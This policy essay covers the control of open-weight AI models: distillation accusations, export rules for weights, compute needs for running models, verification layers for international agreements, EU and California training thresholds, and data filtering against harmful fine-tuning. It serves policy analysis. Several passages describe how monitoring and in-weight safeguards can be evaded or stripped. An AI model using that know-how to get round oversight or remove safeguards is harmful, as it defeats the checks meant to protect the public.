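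American companies made several accusations in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A later report accused seven. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
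|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

The other three were Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. If Alibaba's alleged exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3. Distillation on this scale could replace much expensive post-training data, but the student's developer would still have to pay for pretraining.

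*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. The company connected more than 15,000 users with a campaign that began in July, and attributed its core to people linked to Moonshot AI. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that anonymous sources have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of relying heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their latest models. No public technical record supports this claim.

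Moonshot AI has denied developing its models through distillation. On 9 September, a day after several US agencies accused six Chinese companies, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. Distillation is a normal technique, as the ministry says, but the dispute is partly about permission, because OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models.

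Independent researchers have also been sceptical. Several said in July that nobody had produced evidence for the American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since published counts of accounts or exchanges, but both compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect their logs. If accurate, the counts show that someone collected a lot of data, but not how much the data improved any model. The official disclosures don't measure distillation's contribution either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

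Companies can slow distillation by detecting suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. But the same sources who accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of copying Astra say the two companies turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had become harder to use. A student model's developer can choose among teachers, including open-weight models, which have no accounts to ban, so one company's defences do more to protect its own model than to stop others from acquiring similar capabilities.

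### The attempt to control weights as goods

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued worldwide chip controls, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that also required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The licence requirement had exceptions for companies based in close allies.

The rule exempted published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send a covered model privately to one foreign customer, but not to post it online for everyone. The department judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks at the time. The rule also left out closed models less capable than the best open ones, since there was little point in licensing a model when anyone could download a better one. As open models improved, the set of weights the government could usefully control would have shrunk.

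The threshold would also have been a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of the threshold.

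The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so no one learned whether export controls could keep model weights from spreading. Officials said the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with the many countries it placed in a second tier.

### What control of pretraining buys

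A government that keeps someone from pretraining a model keeps them from having its abilities only until they can get them another way:

delay = the shortest of (time until release, time until theft, time until reproduction)

where release means that any developer publishes an equally capable model, and reproduction includes training a similar model with the help of distillation. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a group held to 10^24 FLOP has to wait 4.2 years to train a model that needs 10^26 today. But if someone else publishes an equivalent after six months, the delay is six months. A tenfold tighter limit would lengthen the first figure to 6.3 years and leave the delay at six months.

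The number of developers matters for the same reason. If five companies have a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing or losing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Once one developer publishes its weights, anyone can get them, whereas a nuclear supplier that ignores agreed export limits provides one buyer with one plant.

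Controls on compute can still lengthen the delay if they slow the developers who publish weights. Most of these developers are in China and appear to be short of chips, so export controls may partly explain the present lag. The effect appears limited, at least for general ability, because Kimi K2.5, whose developer had about a tenth of the compute, came close to GPT-5 within half a year.

AISI regards the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Four to seven months may be enough to patch a large company's software, but it is very little time for a hospital with old equipment or a government that wants to stockpile vaccines.

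### The arguments over open release

One argument for publishing weights is that it gives users control. A hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential data to a supplier, and nobody else can switch the model off. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes this argument for governments, because a supplier can't withdraw weights the state already holds. The preprint makes many sweeping claims, but events have supported this one. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which gave foreign customers a good reason to want an alternative.

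Defenders can use open models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Security teams may also need a model that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack.

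Open weights also bring competition and scrutiny. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. Low prices help people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Researchers can also examine an open model's internals instead of relying on the developer's account, and AISI says some of its safety research needs access to weights.

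The main argument for withholding weights is that release is permanent. A developer can publish a closed model later, but it cannot take back published weights if someone discovers that the model has a dangerous ability. It also loses the ability to monitor for misuse, ban users or repair safeguards. Waiting is therefore valuable when the possible harm is very large and the developer is unsure what the model can do, especially since everyone else bears the risk if the developer guesses wrong.

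Supporters of restraint also doubt that attackers and defenders gain equally. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The attacks on Firefox support his point, since they worked after a fix was published but before it reached users. Defence is even harder in biology, because a software update can't protect people from a new pathogen. Developers could preserve some of the benefits by giving vetted researchers and defenders access to a closed model, though those users would then depend on the company's goodwill.

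Neither case settles the question for all models. Few people would object to publishing the cassava model, and the arguments for restraint apply only to models that could do serious harm. For those, the decision should depend mostly on what is already public. If equally dangerous weights are available, another release adds little risk, and withholding it mainly deprives honest users. The first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability makes the decision for everyone, so that model deserves the most testing before release. American policy has so far taken the opposite approach. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking ability of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

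## What can still be controlled once weights have spread

A government or armed group that has downloaded a capable open-weight model still needs chips to run it and to do any further training. A weapon also requires things that don't come with the download, such as pictures of a target or enriched uranium. A regulator can ask whether each of these is necessary, scarce, visible to outsiders and separable from civilian use.

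### Chips to run the model

Sixteen B200 chips can just about hold the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a useful service also needs memory for the conversations in progress, so 24 chips is a more realistic minimum. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter that the model uses, which gives

tokens per second per chip = peak speed × utilisation ÷ (2 × parameters used per token)

Assume that the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token, and that the chips reach 10% of their peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Each chip then produces 2,250 tokens a second, and 24 chips produce 54,000. At 50 tokens a second for each conversation, which is faster than people read, one copy of the model can handle about 1,000 conversations at once.

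The table extends this to larger deployments, with chips at $5 an hour and 2 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling.

| Copies of the model | Chips | Conversations at once | Rent per hour | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1,000 | $120 | 48 kilowatts |
| 10 | 240 | 10,000 | $1,200 | 480 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 24,000 | 1 million | $120,000 | 48 megawatts |

These figures are rough, and the number of conversations would fall several-fold if users gave the model long documents to read. But the first row hardly depends on the assumed speed. Running one copy for a year costs about $1 million, which any army and many criminal groups could pay, while running a thousand copies costs about $1 billion. Chip controls therefore limit how much an actor can do with a model, but they can't stop an actor with a modest budget from running one.

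How much that matters depends on the use. A planning staff or a small group looking for scientific advice could manage with one copy. An intelligence service trying to attack thousands of networks at once, or read a whole country's messages, would need many. Armed forces also need more hardware if their units have to work without a connection, because each ship or brigade then needs its own chips. They can avoid most of this extra hardware by using a small model such as EdgeRunner's, which runs on a laptop.

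Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, similarly expect the misuse risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial compute and skill. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes such models and so has an interest in the conclusion. Tse and colleagues add that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. People who download that version no longer need the skill, though they still need the chips.

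Outsiders are far more likely to notice a thousand copies than one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a government can, without another state's permission, look for heat and cooling equipment in satellite images, follow electricity use, customs records and large payments, and encourage insiders to talk. A site that draws 48 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes, so a government has a good chance of finding it, though the owner could bury the site or buy its chips through shell companies. One copy draws only about as much power as an electric-car fast charger, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that rough energy measurements may catch only large violations.

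### Six layers of verification for large deployments

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how one state could check what runs in another's data centres without seeing its secrets. They consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. From the literature and 18 expert interviews, they develop six "layers" of verification, each of which might eventually be able to confirm compliance on its own.

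| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of the work they do | States may not trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use and similar signals to estimate total computation, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
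| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their usual means | Third parties find it hard to check the evidence |

Inspectors would have to establish that the chips did the declared work and that this work complies with the rules. They would also have to show that no chips, at known or hidden sites, did anything else. Baker and colleagues adapted this structure from an IAEA framework, and their accounting for compute has the same difficulty as accounting for plutonium in a large reprocessing plant. If inspectors can measure the work of a 100,000-chip data centre to within 1%, the error could equal the output of 1,000 chips, enough to run about 40 undeclared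 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices. Until they do, a determined state could probably get around the layers that depend on hardware. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner, but they work best at large sites, where a violation needs many accomplices. They are less effective when a few loyal employees run one copy of a model.

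Network taps and security features in chips might also help control small deployments. To help contain a closed model, for example, a developer could encrypt its weights so that only approved chips can run them. But anyone can already read published weights and run them on any suitable chip, including any sold before the agreement.

Baker and colleagues think states might be able to verify a limit on frontier models specialised for military purposes, perhaps by checking the training data for weapons data. They concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks. The limit would also require armed forces to accept monitoring devices that a rival had helped to approve. The proposed methods aim to keep data confidential, but governments would be hardest to persuade to try them in military data centres. The six layers suit an agreement between states about large deployments,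 and they depend on the monitored state agreeing to take part.

### Rules that count later training

If an actor's model lacks an ability that light fine-tuning can't add, the actor needs to train it much more. At a large enough scale, this takes as many chips as pretraining. The European Union and California both have rules that count such training.

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model on the European market must document it and meet other duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for models with "systemic risk" and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The Act presumes that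 a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk.

Adapting SALUTE, the South Korean defence model, took about 1/3,300 of the compute used to train its base model. The table compares that fraction with several versions of the one-third threshold, using the earlier estimates of training compute.

| Line for a modifier | FLOP | Multiple of SALUTE's adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 60 |
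| One-third of Qwen3-8B-Base | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1,100 |
| One-third of Kimi K2.5 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3,600 |
| Original compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6,200 |

Park and colleagues could have repeated their adaptation of Qwen3-8B-Base a thousand times without crossing the threshold. Because the threshold is a ratio, people who modify the largest models can use the most compute before reaching it. Someone could train Kimi K2.5 with more compute than Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3-8B-Base and still not count as a provider.

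Those who cross the one-third line when modifying an ordinary model have modest duties. The Commission asks them to document only their changes and the new training data. Someone who modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for that category, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines that set the one-third line aren't legally binding, and the duties apply to models on the EU market. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover an army that adapts a model for its own military use.

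California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, instead counts all the compute used to train a model. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by dividing training into stages. But SALUTE's total, including the base model, is about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, or about one fifty-sixth of the threshold, and the adaptation accounts for only 0.03% of that total.

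SB 53 may also miss someone who downloads a model trained with more compute than the law's threshold and trains it a little more. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and the downloader has used very little. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might in the future pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include most work for the US armed forces.

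Both rules are better suited to companies that add new abilities to existing models. If Cursor really spent more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining its base model, it would be well over the European threshold. Regulators could lower the thresholds enough to cover projects like SALUTE, but they would then also cover projects at hospitals and schools, because the amount of compute doesn't show what a model was trained for.

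### Safeguards inside the weights

Before releasing a model, its developer can try to make the weights less useful for weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that existing safeguards added after pretraining, including those designed to resist tampering, consistently fail within several hundred steps of further training. (A step is one update of the model's parameters.)

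Researchers tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data, and for the others they removed documents that contained terms associated with dangerous biology. In one version, they also used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that contained those terms. The stricter filter, which used only the terms, removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The researchers measured the effect with questions about fairly harmless biology that experts had chosen as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

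The filtered models did much worse on these questions, and no better than chance when they weren't given a list of possible answers. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted further training on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

That is a large improvement from a low starting point. Each of the longest attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, about a fifth of the chip-hours SALUTE used. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be harder to get than compute. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and making truly dangerous data would require rarer expertise. Nobody has yet measured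 how much of that data an attacker would need.

Filtering appears to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It does less for general tendencies, such as producing abusive language. It should therefore help more with biology than with hacking or military planning, which draw on programming and reasoning that the model learns from all kinds of text. This fits Moonshot AI's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, where removing hacking data left most of the model's hacking ability in place. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, and none of the combinations of defences O'Brien and colleagues tried resisted every attack.

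In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL tried to strengthen the method. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

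| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The rising ratio is encouraging because the models people use are much larger. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the largest model tested, so relearning still took little data. Suppression also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. The low figures for filtering alone don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical prose is a different test from answering expert questions.

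In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing knowledge explains the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance*, and argue that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem. A regulator could reasonably ask developers to filter their data, since filtering costs little, but shouldn't treat a filtered model as permanently safe.

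It is hard to check whether developers filter their training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier developers use at least basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result.

An actor can also keep using an older, unfiltered model, so the protection grows only as that model falls behind.

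For new models, Tse and colleagues propose that developers set lower danger thresholds for open release than for closed, and test what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. They recommend releasing models in stages when their safety is in doubt. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. It gave the model to selected security partners, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. The delay gave defenders some time but didn't make the model harmless, since GLM-5.3 is the model that turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

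### Data, sensors and testing

Hacking needs little beyond the model, chips and a connection to the target, so once the weights are public, defenders have to rely mainly on fixing their own systems. Building a physical weapon takes much more. None of the adaptation projects described earlier built one, so their low costs don't include the cost of doing so.

A system that recognises targets needs examples of them. Photographs of a warship are easy to find, as the Zhousidun dataset shows. Recordings of a particular submarine's sound or a new radar's signals are much scarcer, because few outside the armed forces that own the equipment have come close enough to make them. Governments already classify such data, which hardly affects civilians because they have little use for it. But a spy can copy data as easily as weights, and an army can replace missing data with simulations or collect its own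 in combat.

Sensors and vehicles can't be copied like software. A thousand guided missiles need a thousand seekers, engines and warheads, so the builder has to return to the supplier for every new batch. States already restrict many of these goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, lists many thermal cameras. These controls can still limit the number of advanced missiles a state builds. They do much less to limit small drones with ordinary cameras, because factories make the parts in huge numbers for hobbyists, farmers and film crews.

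The builder also has to connect the model to the sensor and the steering, and test whether the system works in rain, smoke or electronic jamming. An army that wants to rely on the weapon can't skip this work, which requires a test site and engineers who understand both the software and the weapon. Other states can often see a long-range missile test from space, but they would probably miss a drone flying inside a warehouse. A terrorist group willing to accept many failures needs less testing than an army, so a control at this stage would hinder the army more.

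### Materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is still getting the fissile material. A model that answers questions about weapon design would help with a problem that three young physicists largely solved on paper in the 1960s. It can't reduce the roughly 193 SWU needed for each kilogram of bomb-grade uranium. It might help engineers build and run an enrichment plant, in which case more states could make fissile material and inspectors would have more places to watch. Inspectors could still count the material itself, so safeguards become more important as models improve.

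A chemical weapon still requires physical ingredients, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's declarations and inspections don't depend on how the builder learned to make it. Because the convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, a state can also prosecute someone who makes an unlisted poison for use as a weapon. Inspectors are less likely to notice the small quantity a terrorist might use, so police and suppliers have to recognise a suspicious purchase among many ordinary ones.

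Material controls are weakest in biology, because living agents reproduce and DNA synthesis screening covers only some of the ways to obtain them. Much of the remaining protection comes from the practical skill that laboratory work requires. A model that could coach a beginner through that work would weaken this protection, and regulators would have few later steps they could control. The case for filtering training data and withholding dangerous models is therefore strongest in biology.

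### Rules on how people use a model

A legislature can forbid a use of AI no matter where the user got the model, but authorities can enforce the law only if someone detects the use. A company that hosts a model can see suspicious requests and close the user's account, but nobody can do this when a user runs downloaded weights on private machines.

This also weakens laws that rely on developers to report safety incidents. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer whose model runs on thousands of private computers may never discover such an incident.

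Private use can also look ordinary. An engineer who trains a model to recognise lorries may be working for a traffic authority or a drone unit, and the training run is much the same. Police usually get clearer evidence from what the person does next, such as buying explosives or testing a weapon. The law can then punish the use of AI along with the rest of the plot, but it was the physical act that revealed the plot. The penalty is also unlikely to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

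Rules on use have more effect on armed forces that follow the law. These forces have contracts, budgets, training manuals and many employees, which leave records for auditors and courts. In national weapons reviews, a government's lawyers also check whether new weapons comply with international law. They can examine the finished system, although the government is then judging itself.

Insiders can expose a violation that leaves no public record. Wasil and colleagues cite a US financial regulator's programme that pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties. Three whistleblowers helped reveal in 2016 that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. A similar programme might work against a company or ministry that secretly adapts a model for a banned weapon. It is less likely to work against a small group of friends,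 or in a country where the government can imprison the whistleblower's family.
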